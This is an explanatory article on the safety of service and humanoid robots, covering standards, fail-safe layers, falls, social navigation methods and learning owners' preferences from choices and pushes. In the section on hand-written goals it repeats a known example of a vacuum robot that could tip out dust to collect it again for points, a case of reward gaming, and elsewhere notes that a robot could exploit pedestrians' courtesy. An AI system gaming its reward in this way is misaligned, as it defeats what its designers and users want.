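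Developers keep learned software out of this layer mainly because they can't test it thoroughly enough. ISO 13849, a standard for the control systems of machines, grades safety functions by how rarely they fail dangerously. At its performance level *d*, a function fails dangerously less than once in a million hours. To show this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, a team would need about three million hours without a dangerous failure. A fleet of 2,000 robots working ten hours a day would take 150 days, and people would be exposed to the untested system throughout. Retraining the model could change its behaviour in any situation, so the team would then have to start the test again.

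Engineers can check a scanner, a short program and a brake by calculating how often each part fails, tracing what happens when it does, and testing every branch of the program. The result still holds when someone updates the planner. Makers of industrial robots face similar demands. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, spells out more of what their control systems must do to keep people safe, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*.

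A developer can combine learned software with the simple layer. The simple layer sets a maximum speed and a minimum gap that nothing can override, while the learned software makes the robot more cautious, for instance by slowing it near children. A laser scanner can't distinguish a toddler from a waste bin or anticipate what a person is about to do. Learned software may do both, so a robot without it would probably injure more people. If the learned software misses a toddler, the robot won't slow down as it should near a child, but the maximum speed and minimum gap still apply.

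The simple layer also has gaps. The beam of a scanner at shin height passes over hair on the floor and under an arm hanging from a bed. Developers fill such gaps with redundant sensing, in which two or more sensors detect the same thing and any of them can stop the robot. If each of two sensors misses one person in a thousand and their errors are independent, both miss the same person only once in a million encounters. But if something blinds both sensors once in ten thousand encounters, the pair misses about one person in ten thousand, a hundred times the rate for independent errors.

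Two identical cameras will often fail together, because the same glare affects both. Reflections and dust can disrupt perception in factories, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). It is better to combine sensors that work on different principles, such as a laser scanner and ultrasound, and to add a bumper that, as a last resort, cuts the drive when it touches something. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies of humanoid safety and found that work on physical safety emphasises collision avoidance with several kinds of sensor, along with flexible mechanisms and control that copes with faults and falls.

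Extra sensors also cause more false alarms, since any one of them can stop the robot. A robot that stops for every plastic bag blocks corridors, and its operator will be tempted to make the sensors less sensitive. The team should therefore count false stops as well as missed people during testing. The checks in this layer also can't catch harm that involves no collision, such as when a robot misunderstands an instruction and gently hands a child a cup of boiling water.

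### Safe states and falls

When a wheeled robot detects a fault it can't handle, it can cut power to its motors and let the brakes close. It stays upright without power or active control because it stands on three or more wheels with its weight between them.

A two-legged robot stays up only because its motors constantly correct its balance. Pressing the red button stops an ordinary robot, Prather told t3n, but a humanoid will probably fall over, which can be more dangerous than letting it carry on. At a trade fair, the humanoid Digit had been moving boxes for some time when it collapsed face first onto the concrete, along with whatever it was carrying. The article mentions no injury. Walls or laser barriers separate Digit from the staff in the warehouse where it works.

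The energies are large. t3n gives the size of such a machine as 1.80 m and 65 kg. If its centre of mass drops by 0.8 m as it falls, it releases

65 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.8 m ≈ 510 J

That is about nine times the energy of the 50 kg hospital robot at full speed, although someone underneath wouldn't absorb all of it. A speed limit does little to reduce this hazard because the robot can fall from a standstill.

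Developers can reduce the danger of a robot falling by giving it time to lower itself before it loses power. Agility was adding functions to Digit so that it could slow gently when someone came too close, instead of losing power at once. Velagapudi suggested that it might also put down its load and drop to its hands and knees before switching off. If its centre of mass then had only 0.3 m left to fall, the fall would release about 190 J. A small backup battery could power the robot for the few seconds it needs to get down if the main one fails.

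This works only while the legs and balance software are working. It doesn't help if a knee motor fails or a foot slips, so the team also has to consider where the robot will land. Keeping people farther away than the robot's height plus its reach would protect them, which is feasible in a warehouse but not in a hallway at home. There, a lighter, shorter robot is safer, and a humanoid upper body on a wide wheeled base is safer still. The wheeled robot can't climb stairs, but buyers who live on one floor give up very little by choosing it.

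Balancing also makes it harder to keep the safety layer simple. On a wheeled robot, the layer can override all the other software by cutting the power. A humanoid needs its balance controller to reach a safe state, so that controller becomes part of the safety system. Developers often train it by trial and error in simulation, and then they can't check it as thoroughly as a brake. No one seems to have fully solved this problem, which is a strong reason to keep humanoids away from people who can't get out of the way.

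### What the standards cover and leave out

The second edition of ISO 13482 was close to publication in mid-2026. ISO registered the final draft for formal approval in July 2025, and in June 2026 ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* still listed it as a draft in the approval phase. *Robotics*, the project page of the German standards institute DIN, also listed it as a planned document that month. The 2014 edition, which covers "personal care robots", stands until ISO publishes the new one, which extends to service robots in both personal and commercial use.

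Even so, many of the robots that people meet fall partly or wholly outside it. The 2024 ISO draft excludes cleaning robots and lawn mowers that have their own electrical standards, which probably removes most of the robots in private homes. It also excludes medical devices, toys, anything that travels faster than 20 km/h, and self-driving cargo carriers that come under a separate standard. Some pavement delivery robots may belong in that last group. The draft has no requirements for operating in road traffic, although delivery robots regularly cross roads, and it doesn't apply to robots made before its publication.

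When BSI made the case for a new standard, no existing ISO standard covered industrial robots that balance actively. The standard for driverless trucks excluded them, the one for industrial robots didn't deal with the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 didn't apply in industrial settings. ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. It covers robots, with legs or wheels, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power.

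A committee was still reviewing a draft standard in June 2026. According to ZDNet Korea, Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, told a conference that ISO aims to publish it around May 2028. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. Their leader, Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics, told t3n that the group wants to standardise the goal and let designers choose the method. That seems sensible while nobody knows which method works best, but testers will need a way to judge whether, say, kneeling within four seconds is good enough.

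ISO's new standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict their access, which rules out homes, shops and pavements. For other settings, it refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482. The ISO draft of ISO 13482 has clauses on mechanical stability, stability control and power failure. Its contents list shows a whole chapter on wearable robots but no separate part for robots that need power to stand.

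Standards work elsewhere may eventually help. China's draft plan calls for at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028, including some on safety, Xinhua reported in August 2026. A new international test standard for legged service robots covers stairs, slopes and obstacles, according to the Russian news report *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (2026). The standard measures how well a robot moves, so a robot could climb stairs very well and still be unsafe if it lost power halfway up.

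A company that sells a two-legged robot to households has to put together much of its own safety case. It can use ISO 13482 for the general hazards and borrow from the draft industrial standard for falls. But that draft is written for sites where the public is kept out, and a household robot shares its space with the family.

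## How should a robot move among people?

A robot can stay within every speed and force limit and still disrupt the place where it works. For *Walking with Robots*, researchers filmed two commercial cleaning robots, one chest-high and one hip-high, in a large European airport. They chose 40 episodes from six hours of video and transcribed 22 short clips moment by moment. The robots mostly avoided collisions, but passengers kept having to work around them.

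In one clip, a robot stopped in front of two groups of passengers, although it would probably have been out of their way if it had kept going. The passengers stopped too, because they couldn't tell whether it was letting them pass or had got stuck. After a few seconds they began to walk round it. Then the robot set off again, and a mother had to pull her child along to get past in time. Researchers had already described this "halting problem" in self-driving cars.

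Another robot headed for the gap between the first and second people in a café queue. They moved apart to let it through, but it stayed where it was, wiggled, and finally went round the far side, where a third person had to get out of its way. Outside a toilet, a robot drove between a couple and their bags and later stopped in front of the door.

The researchers picked clips in which such problems were clear, so the clips don't show how often the problems occur. The delays were short and the airport considered the robots a success, but that success depended partly on passengers making room and cleaners taking over. When passengers from a newly arrived plane streamed through a gate and trapped one robot, a supervisor had to drive it away.

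### Distance and groups

The simplest social rule for a robot is to keep its distance. Roboticists have borrowed distances from the anthropologist Edward Hall, who described the space that people keep around themselves. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the idea with an "intimate" zone that extends 0.45 m from a person and a "personal" zone that extends 1.2 m.

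A robot often can't keep to these distances. If a corridor is 1.6 m wide, the robot 0.65 m and the person 0.5 m, the gap between them is at most 0.45 m, even when they are against opposite walls. A robot programmed never to enter anyone's personal zone could not pass anyone there. People in a lift or a crowd accept less room than they want in an empty hall, and the distance they prefer also varies with culture and personality.

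Distance also doesn't show who is with whom. Pedestrians avoid walking through the middle of a group, even when the gap is wide enough. The people in the café queue may have been strangers, but their order mattered to them. A robot that models them as three separate obstacles will treat the gap between the first and second as a clear path.

### The robot that freezes

Making a robot more cautious can make it worse at moving among people. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes how, when a robot's surroundings become too complex, its planner rates every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or dithers on the spot.

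One cause is uncertainty about where people will be. Suppose two people are walking towards a robot in a hall 4 m wide, each in the middle of their own half. If the software's uncertainty about their positions grows by half a metre per second in every direction, after two seconds each person could be anywhere in a circle 2 m across. The two circles fill the width of the hall, so the planner finds no safe path, although the people will actually leave about 1.5 m between them.

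Better prediction would help here, but it wouldn't fully solve the problem. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats an argument from earlier work that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where each person would go in its absence. In a dense stream of people, there may be no gap wide enough for the robot until it starts to move and someone makes room, so a planner that doesn't account for this can leave the robot waiting indefinitely.

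A robot can sometimes avoid getting boxed in by pedestrians. The method in *Frozone* (2020) predicts where this is likely to happen and steers the robot away from that area. The paper acknowledges that, above a certain crowd density, a robot can't completely avoid freezing unless people cooperate.

### Comfort zones and forces

Developers usually build a comfort zone into the cost function, so that the robot can enter it at a price. Let the cost of a path be

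*C* = *L* + *w* × exp(−*d*² / (2*σ*²))

where *L* is the length of the path in metres, *d* is the closest the robot comes to a person, *σ* sets how far the discomfort spreads, and *w* sets how much it matters. Take *σ* = 0.6 m. Path A is 10 m long and passes someone at 0.5 m, while path B is 10.6 m long and passes at 1.2 m. The costs are

- path A: 10 + 0.707*w*
- path B: 10.6 + 0.135*w*

The detour wins once 0.571*w* is more than 0.6, which means once *w* exceeds about 1.05.

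A larger *σ* can make the robot less likely to take the detour. If the developer doubles *σ* to 1.2 m to make the robot more considerate, the robot takes the detour only when *w* exceeds about 1.9. With such a wide zone, both paths count as uncomfortably close, so the robot gains less by moving away. A developer who widens the zone therefore has to raise *w* as well.

This formula also makes robots drive between people who are talking. Suppose two people stand talking 2 m apart, and the cost function adds up the discomfort of each. Driving between them, 1 m from both, scores 0.50*w*. Going round the outside, 1 m from the nearer person, scores 0.25*w*. With *w* = 1.05, the robot will cut between them whenever going round adds more than 26 cm to its path. To prevent this, the developer has to add a separate penalty for crossing a group, and the software has to recognise groups.

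In a force model, which researchers first used to simulate pedestrians, the destination pulls the robot forward while people and walls push it away. A typical version gives the robot an acceleration of

*a* = (*v*₀ − *v*) / *τ* − *A* × exp(−*d* / *B*)

when someone is straight ahead. Here *v*₀ is the speed it wants, *v* its present speed and *τ* the time it takes to adjust, while *A* and *B* set the strength and reach of the push. The calculation is quick and produces smooth movement. Shiba, Obata and colleagues (2026), in *Look Further*, cite a test by Kivrak and colleagues in which people found a robot that used such a model more comfortable and less threatening than one with no social behaviour.

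But the forces can cancel out. With *v*₀ = 1 m/s, *τ* = 0.5 s, *A* = 4 m/s² and *B* = 0.5 m (illustrative values), a robot heading straight for a person standing still stops about 35 cm in front of them. Nothing in the equation pushes it sideways, so it stays there, inside the person's intimate zone. Developers add a sideways force or a separate route planner to get it moving again.

### Predicting who will yield

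Joint prediction treats the robot as another member of the crowd and estimates how everyone will adjust to everyone else, whereas a cost function or force model can treat people as moving obstacles. The software considers possible sets of paths, each with one path for the robot and one for each person. It scores each set by multiplying the likelihoods of the individual paths by a factor that falls when two paths come close together. The robot briefly follows its path from the most likely set, and then the software repeats the process with new observations.

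*Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017) gives 1 − exp(−*d*² / (2*γ*)) as a plausible factor for each moment. Suppose a robot and a woman are walking towards each other. They will pass 0.2 m apart if both keep straight, 0.7 m apart if one steps aside, and 1.2 m apart if both do. Say each has a 70% chance of keeping straight when alone, and *γ* = 0.36 m². Looking only at the moment when they pass, the scores are

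| | Woman keeps straight | Woman steps aside |
|---|---|---|
| Robot keeps straight | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Robot steps aside | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The model predicts that one of them will give way, but it doesn't favor either. If the developer slightly raises the robot's chance of keeping straight, to 80%, the score for the woman stepping aside rises to 0.12 and the score for the robot doing so falls to 0.07. The robot then keeps straight and relies on her to move. She may well do so, since pedestrians in Seoul consistently made way for delivery robots. But a robot that is good at predicting people's courtesy can also exploit it, and someone in a wheelchair may have nowhere to go. The developer should make the robot yield unless there is a good reason for it to go first.

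*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) tested joint prediction on real crowds. Over about three months, the researchers completed 488 runs in a university cafeteria, where a robot with a top speed of 0.3 m/s had to travel 6 m through the lunchtime crowd. An operator stopped the robot if it came within 1 m of someone and neither was acting to avoid a collision, and they counted that run as unsafe.

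A planner that predicted each person's movement separately was unsafe in 63% of runs, compared with 19% for the best joint model. It tended to creep along the walls, where it had little room for error. A simpler planner that only slowed or stopped was always safe, but it made no progress above 0.55 people per square metre. People driving the robot by remote control did better than all the software.

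The separate planner's runs were unsafe 63% of the time and the joint planner's 19%, partly because the joint planner did more of its runs when the cafeteria was fairly empty. If it had faced the same mix of crowd densities as the separate planner, and failed as often at each density as Trautman and colleagues recorded, about 32% of its runs would have been unsafe, which is still half the separate planner's rate. Above 0.8 people per square metre both planners kept failing, so a robot that uses joint prediction still needs a safety layer and still needs to be kept out of the densest crowds.

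People also have to notice a robot before they can cooperate with it. Once the room filled up, diners could hardly see the first version, a low base with a camera and laptop. The researchers built it up to roughly the size of a human torso and gave it a sun hat and a tablet for a face.

### Learning from people and from language

Developers can record how people walk and train the software to imitate them, instead of writing the rules themselves. The model may copy the recorded movements directly, or the developer may look for a cost function that makes those movements the best choice. *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2017) applies learning to joint prediction, using recordings of pedestrians to produce more natural paths. In a study by Xiao and colleagues, cited by Shiba and colleagues, a robot learned from an expert's demonstrations. People rated it above a conventional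 planner at a blind corner and when a pedestrian blocked its way.

Demonstrations contain customs that nobody thought to write down, but copying them has drawbacks. A long delivery robot can't turn sideways to slip through a gap as a person can. Recordings from a busy station will include people pushing past each other, and may include very few wheelchair users. The developer has to choose whose behaviour to copy, and then check what the robot does in situations missing from the recordings.

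Vision-language models, large AI models trained on images and text, may be able to supply some of the missing context. The software sends the model a camera image and a prompt about what the people are doing and where the robot should go. If the answer is "they are queuing, so pass behind them", for example, the software increases the planner's penalty for crossing the queue. The ordinary planner still plans the movement, and the safety layer can still stop it.

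This arrangement suits facts that change slowly. If an answer takes two seconds, someone walking at 1.4 m/s will have moved 2.8 m, so the robot can't rely on the answer to avoid people. It could use the answer to recognise a queue or a toilet entrance, the kind of information the airport robots lacked. Like other learned software, the model should be able to make the robot more cautious but not less. Developers should also compare the model with a much simpler method, such as marking the café and the toilets on the robot's map.

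### Moving aside early

Shiba and colleagues at Woven by Toyota, a Toyota subsidiary, took a simpler approach. Their delivery robot is 65 cm wide and 125 cm tall, travels at 0.4 m/s, and was meant for apartment buildings in Toyota's experimental Woven City in Japan. It drives down the middle of the corridor until it detects someone about 8 m ahead, then moves to the left, the customary side there.

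A pilot with ten people and a hidden operator led to the choice of 8 m as the distance at which the robot reacts to a person. When it reacted at 2 or 4 m, its abrupt movement made people feel less safe. At 6 m it felt uncomfortably close, and at 10 m some people found the manoeuvre confusing. The robot's speed partly explains this. It can move sideways at no more than 0.2 m/s, and a person walking towards it at 1.4 m/s closes a gap of 1.2 m in about 0.7 seconds. In that time, the robot could shift only 13 cm.

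In the main study, 42 company employees each walked 15 m through a mock corridor. They met the robot head-on four times, once with each behaviour: changing lane at 8 m, stopping at 1.2 m, slowing at 1.2 m, and keeping a constant speed. After each walk, they rated the robot on seven-point scales. The researchers left out one participant who had provoked the robot.

The lane change scored 5.15 for safety and 5.49 for smoothness, significantly better than any of the alternatives. It also scored 5.43 for politeness, which was better than all the alternatives according to the study's summary, but in the detailed results the difference was significant only against slowing down and constant speed. People didn't reach the end of the corridor any sooner with the lane change, although some thought they had.

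People may have liked the extra space as much as the early warning. After changing lane, the robot was 45 cm from the wall, compared with 65 cm in the other three conditions, which left more room to pass. One participant gave that reason. Separating the two effects would require testing a robot that drives 45 cm from the wall all the way. Early movement probably helps by itself, because some people in the pilot were uneasy about a robot that stayed at the side, as they didn't know whether it might suddenly move out.

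The same rule didn't help at blind corners, where the robot couldn't see people from far enough away. The participants disagreed about which behaviour was best there, and many barely noticed a difference. All the participants were in their twenties to fifties and worked for the company that developed the robot. The researchers say future studies should include children, older people and people with disabilities, all of whom the robot would meet in a real apartment building.

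### Eight principles and how they conflict

Moving aside early satisfies several social demands at once, but often a robot can't satisfy them all. Francis and colleagues drew up eight principles for robots that move among people, following discussions at a research symposium in 2022:

- Safety: protect people, other robots and the surroundings.
- Comfort: don't cause annoyance or stress.
- Legibility: behave so that others can understand the robot's goals.
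- Politeness: be respectful and considerate, both in moving and in communicating.
- Social competency: follow social, political and legal norms for sharing space.
- Understanding others: predict what people will do and accommodate it.
- Proactivity: take the initiative to prevent or resolve a problem.
- Contextual appropriateness: behave properly for the place, the task and the people present.

Politeness and proactivity conflict when a robot and a nurse reach a narrow doorway together. If the robot waits politely and the nurse waits to see what it will do, neither gets through. The robot could end the deadlock by going first, but it might cut her off. If it has time to spare, it could wait and say "after you", which is both polite and proactive. But Francis and colleagues accept that politeness matters less than the task when the robot is bringing an emergency drug to a doctor.

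They suggest treating the first seven principles as goals to optimise, with weights set by the context. That is reasonable for politeness and comfort but risky for safety, because a sufficiently urgent delivery can then outweigh the risk of hitting someone. The robot should therefore stay within the safety layer's limits whatever the weights, and use the weights only to choose among the actions that remain. The hospital should also decide which deliveries count as urgent, because an operator paid per delivery has an incentive to label every parcel urgent.

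Robots are a long way from handling such conflicts well. *A Survey on Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (Singamaneni et al., 2023) reviewed 193 articles and found that most research deals with detecting people, avoiding discomfort and showing the robot's intentions. Less of it deals with robots that assess and resolve a conflict, even when this hinders their own task, because people's intentions are hard to predict. The principles came from discussions among experts, so they are a useful design checklist but don't show how much people care about each one. Measuring whether a robot follows them is a separate problem for testing.

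### Showing where the robot is going

The nurse at the doorway would have less trouble if she could tell what the robot was about to do. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two kinds of movement that people often confuse. Movement is predictable if it matches what someone who already knows the robot's goal would expect, and legible if it lets someone who doesn't know the goal work it out early.

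Suppose a robot is crossing a lobby with two doors 8 m ahead, one 2 m to the left of its starting point and the other 2 m to the right, and is heading for the one on the right. An observer expects robots to take short paths, so each extra metre in the robot's route to a door makes that door less likely to be its goal by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). If the robot drives straight at the door, then after it has moved 4 m forward the observer will be about 71% sure that it is going right. If it swings out early, so that by then the door is straight ahead, the observer will be 84% sure, and the whole trip will be only 23 cm longer.

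This is a simplified version of a model that Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, tested online with 432 people. Participants watched a video of a dot, a two-armed robot or a person reaching for one of two objects, and stopped it when they knew which. On a score that rewarded quick, correct answers, legible movements averaged 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73, a real but small effect. In further tests, exaggerating the movement helped only up to a point, after which people became less confident and more inclined to think the robot was going for neither object.

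These videos showed reaching, so they are weak evidence about robots in corridors. The pilot in Japan had a similar result, though, when a lane change at 10 m confused people. In both cases, a movement has to be clear enough to notice but still make sense as a way of reaching a goal.

People around a blind corner can't see how a robot is moving, so Shiba and colleagues suggest adding light or sound there. Francis and colleagues compare this to restaurant staff calling out "corner". Sound travels around corners and reaches people who are blind or looking at their phones, while a light projected on the floor can show deaf people which way the robot will turn. Since neither signal reaches everyone, using both makes sense, though not at every corner of a hospital ward at night. The signal also has to match the movement. If the robot signals a left turn and then stops, passers-by have to work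 out what both the signal and the stop mean.

Clear signals can also lead people to trust a robot too much. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) let participants see how a robot behaved in an ordinary task, then set off fire alarms and artificial smoke to see whether people followed its directions. In *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, Wagner (2024), who took part in that research, summarises his work as showing that people tend to overtrust robots and rely on them when they shouldn't.

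Many more service robots will wait beside people at a kerb than will lead anyone out of a burning building. If a delivery robot's sensors miss a cyclist and it displays "safe to cross", a pedestrian may step out without looking. The display should describe only what the robot is doing, such as "I am waiting". A robot that guides people must be able to tell them when it is lost, and staff must be able to take over.

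### Local customs

Some cultural differences are easy to program. Shiba and colleagues' robot uses a map in which every 5 cm square has an arrow showing the customary direction of travel. When someone approaches, the planner adds a penalty of 1 for moving against the arrow, 0.5 for moving across it and 0 for moving along it. In a country where people keep right, the developer can reverse the arrows.

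Other customs are harder to handle, such as how close to stand, who gives way to whom, and whether it is rude for a machine to speak first. Francis and colleagues cite studies of such norms in robotics that concluded the subject needs more work. Shiba and colleagues excluded anyone who had lived in Japan for less than a year, so that participants would know the local traffic rules, but a robot in an apartment building will also meet tourists and new arrivals. In an airport, few passengers may share the local custom, so a robot there should be safer if its behaviour doesn't depend on people knowing the rule. For example, it can slow early and leave a wide gap on one side.

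Developers also should not assume that everyone in a country wants the same thing. In the Japanese study, some participants wanted a clear sign that the robot had noticed them, while others preferred to give way and let it carry on as normal.

### Is slow and predictable better than socially clever?

Some developers argue that a robot should move slowly, follow a few fixed rules and let people adapt to it. People adapt very well, but only if they know what the robot will do. Shiba and colleagues chose a simple movement over a learned one so that their robot would behave consistently, and most of its success came from a single rule about when to move left. A fixed rule is also easier to test.

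However, a slow, predictable robot can still be inconsiderate. In the same study, slowing down near people scored worse than moving aside. Stopping was unpopular in the pilot, but in an online survey by Tsui and colleagues, people who watched videos of a robot in a corridor rated it the most polite behaviour. People in the pilot may have liked stopping less because they had to get past the robot themselves. A robot moving at 0.4 m/s in a crowd walking at 1.4 m/s forces everybody behind it to go round, and a cleaning robot that follows its fixed route into a queue is predictable but still a nuisance.

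The simple approach works best where people do only a few things, as in an apartment corridor where nearly everyone is coming or going. Even there, the rule worked because its developers had learned which side people use and how early they want to see the robot move. In a busier place, developers can often avoid the need for social skill by choosing when and where the robot works. The airport's cleaners already preferred to run their robots at night, when the gates were quieter. For daytime cleaning, a robot could use the arrivals timetable to avoid gates at busy times, even without software for interpreting crowds.

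## How can a robot learn what someone wants and accept correction?

People in the Japanese corridor study wanted different things from the same robot. One setting can't satisfy them all, and a developer can't visit every building to ask. With preference learning, the robot's software uses a person's choices, demonstrations or corrections to estimate what they want. Preference learning can also help with the more basic problem that developers rarely manage to write down everything that matters.

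### What a hand-written goal leaves out

Karnan (2024), in *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences*, gives the example of a robot that tramples a flower bed while trying to reach a place outdoors without hitting anything. Suppose the straight route is 20 m long and crosses 3 m of flowers, while the path around the bed is 26 m. If the developer scored only distance and collisions, the straight route would score better, because it is 6 m shorter and driving over flowers doesn't count as a collision.

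The developer can add a penalty for each metre of flowers, and any penalty above 2 will make the robot go round them. But the next garden may have wet cement, seedlings or a child's chalk drawing. The developer would have to anticipate each one and decide how many metres of detour it is worth, and owners would disagree about the answers. A badly chosen score can also reward the wrong behaviour. Karnan repeats a well-known example of a vacuum cleaner that earns points for collecting dust, and so might tip the dust out and collect it again.

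In one of Karnan's experiments, an operator ranked types of ground instead of setting a penalty for each. A four-legged Spot robot first walked over eight kinds of ground, including grass, mulch and brick. Its software learned to group patches that had similar camera images and similar readings from the sensors in the robot's joints and feet. The operator then ranked sample pictures from each group, and the planner added a penalty for low-ranked ground to its usual penalties for distance and obstacles.

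The researchers counted a trial as a failure if the robot missed its goal or stepped on ground that ranked below anything on the operator's route. The robot succeeded in all five trials at each of five places on a university campus, while a planner that considered only distance and obstacles failed every time. At a sixth place, the operator first ranked pavement above grass and then ranked them equal. The robot changed its route to match, without learning the types of ground again.

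These trials are good evidence that a robot can follow a ranking, but they don't settle whose ranking it should follow. The person driving a robot may care less about a lawn than the person who mows it. Karnan's software can also give unfamiliar ground the same rank as known ground that feels similar, so pebble paving gets the rank of concrete. That seems reasonable for pebbles, but a newly sown lawn may feel much like a dirt path and could wrongly get the same rank.

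### Showing the robot what to do

A person can also teach a robot by driving it. The software records what the sensors detect and what the driver does at each moment. It then copies the driver or works out a cost function from the route, as it can with recordings of pedestrians.

In the last section's example, path A passes someone at 0.5 m, and path B is 60 cm longer but passes at 1.2 m. If *w* is the weight on that person's discomfort, B is the better path only when *w* is more than about 1.05. If the driver takes B, the software can infer that *w* is probably higher than that.

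In Karnan's project, four people drove two robots around campus to collect demonstrations, covering 40 km in 138 drives, often through crowds. The researchers trained software to copy their driving and tested it on a real Spot robot indoors with 14 participants. Each participant stood in the robot's way in one scenario and walked towards it in the other. On five-point scales, they rated the learned behaviour 4.39 for consideration and 4.71 for safety, compared with 2.86 and 2.89 for a standard planner. That planner wasn't designed to be considerate, so it was a weak baseline.

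Imitation did less well in later trials at two universities. On a wheeled robot, software that only copied the drivers scored 2.49 when it met someone at an intersection and 2.84 at a narrow doorway, while the standard planner scored 3.98 and 4.08. The copying software sometimes failed to reach its goal, and sometimes the researchers had to take over to prevent a collision.

The standard planner's route was already close to the human driver's in more than 80% of the recorded situations, so the researchers kept it and trained a classifier that switched to the imitating software only where the two were likely to differ. When someone approached the wheeled robot head-on, this hybrid scored 4.04, against 2.66 for the standard planner and 3.63 for imitation alone. At the doorway it did slightly worse than the standard planner. Only ten people took part in each scenario, but the pattern suggests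 that developers should use imitation for the exceptions and leave routine driving to a planner they understand.

Learning from demonstrations assumes that the demonstrators behave as people would like the robot to behave. It may also assume that they all behave roughly alike. Karnan trained software to tell which of two people was driving from ten seconds of data, and it was right about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both driving styles may be polite, but a simple imitation method can average them. If one driver passes people on the left and the other on the right, the averaged path leads straight into the person.

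### Choosing between two behaviours

People who can't drive a robot well can still say which of two behaviours they prefer. The software starts with a belief, which is a probability for each possible value of *w*. It shows the person two paths, works out how likely their choice would be under each value of *w*, and updates the belief. A common formula for the chance of choosing B is

*P*(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*C*_A − *C*_B)))

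where *C*_A and *C*_B are the costs of the two paths. If the costs are equal, the chance is one half. The cheaper B is, the more likely the person is to choose it, but the formula allows for mistakes.

Suppose *w* can only be 3, for someone who cares a lot about giving people room, or 0.5, for someone who cares little.

| | *w* = 3 | *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of path A | 12.12 | 10.35 |
| Cost of path B | 11.01 | 10.67 |
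| Chance of choosing B | 0.75 | 0.42 |

If the software starts with even odds and the person chooses B, its belief in *w* = 3 rises to

0.5 × 0.75 / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.42) ≈ 0.64

Each further choice of B multiplies the odds by about 1.8. After five in a row, the odds are about 18 to 1, and the belief is about 0.95.

The calculation treats the five answers as independent. If the robot shows the same two paths five times, the person may repeat their first answer, and the calculation will then give high confidence based on one opinion. The calculation also assumes that people judge the paths only by what the cost function measures. In a small study in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared pairs of simulated movements with the scores displayed above them. In some close comparisons, most of them preferred the lower-scoring movement, because a movement can score well and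 still look clumsy.

The software can learn faster by choosing its comparisons carefully. If two paths pass a person at the same distance and differ only in length, the software learns nothing about *w* from the answer. If one path passes at 20 cm and the other passes at 1.2 m but is 1.4 m longer, a single choice of the longer path raises the belief from 0.5 to 0.73 instead of 0.64.

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) automates this search. The software draws several possible sets of weights from its current belief, plans the best route for each, and shows the pair of routes whose comparison should be most informative. It can also alter the simulated surroundings, such as by turning grass into gravel, when the real streets never include the choice being tested.

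The researchers compared the new method with two others in a study of 25 participants, who each answered six comparisons per task with each method. In the delivery task, the researchers told participants to steer the robot away from asphalt roads, but mentioned that crossing grass might use more energy. They then measured how well the learned scores matched the intended ones, with 1 as a perfect match. The median was 0.78 for the new method, 0.57 for one that compared random routes in random surroundings, and 0.38 for one that tried small variations on its best guess. Participants saw the routes as arrows in a simulation, and the researchers later used the learned preferences on physical robots.

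A robot could reasonably ask a new owner for six answers. But the researchers gave participants a preference to express, so the study can't show how consistent people are about their own preferences.

### When a choice misleads

People often choose for reasons that the software has no information about. Suppose someone really does care about giving others room, with *w* = 3, but is late for work, so each extra metre now counts as four. The extra 60 cm then counts as 2.4, which outweighs the 1.7 for the extra room, so they choose path A about two times in three.

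Software that has no information about the hurry treats this as evidence that the owner doesn't mind crowding people. After three choices of A, the probability it assigns to *w* = 3 falls from 0.5 to about 0.07. The robot may then crowd people at weekends too, when the owner has plenty of time.

A constraint on the person's choices can mislead the robot even more. If path B has a step, a wheelchair user guiding the robot will take path A every time. Those choices carry no information about *w*, so the belief should stay at 0.5. If the software doesn't account for the step ruling out B, the belief reaches 0.07 after three trips here as well, and more data increases the error.

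A partial remedy is to have the software treat each choice as weaker evidence. If it assumes that people choose at random half the time, five choices of B raise its belief to only 0.82 instead of 0.95. This slows the error from hurried choices but doesn't remove it, because hurried people lean towards the shorter path rather than choosing at random. It is better to record the circumstances, such as the time of day and whether both options were really open, and to ask before applying what someone did on a busy morning to the rest of their week.

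### Pushes and spoken corrections

An owner who sees the robot heading too close to someone may push it away. An ordinary compliant robot gives way and then returns to its plan, while a learning robot treats the push as evidence that the plan was wrong.

In the two-path example, suppose *w* is 0.5, so the robot plans to take path A, and its owner pushes it out to path B. The owner has accepted an extra 60 cm to reduce the discomfort score from 0.707 to 0.135. A simple learning rule multiplies that reduction by a learning rate and adds the result to *w*. With a rate of 1, *w* rises from 0.5 to 1.07, which is just enough for the robot to choose B by itself next time.

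The experiments in *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) compared a robot that learned from being pushed with one that only gave way. Participants had to push a robot that was carrying a cup too close to their body, and guide it away from a laptop. The learning robot did its tasks better and needed less effort from them.

This assumes that a push is deliberate and meant to improve the path. With a learning rate of 1, an accidental bump from a shopping trolley changes the robot's behaviour as much as a push from the owner. A lower rate reduces the effect of accidental bumps, but the owner has to push more often.

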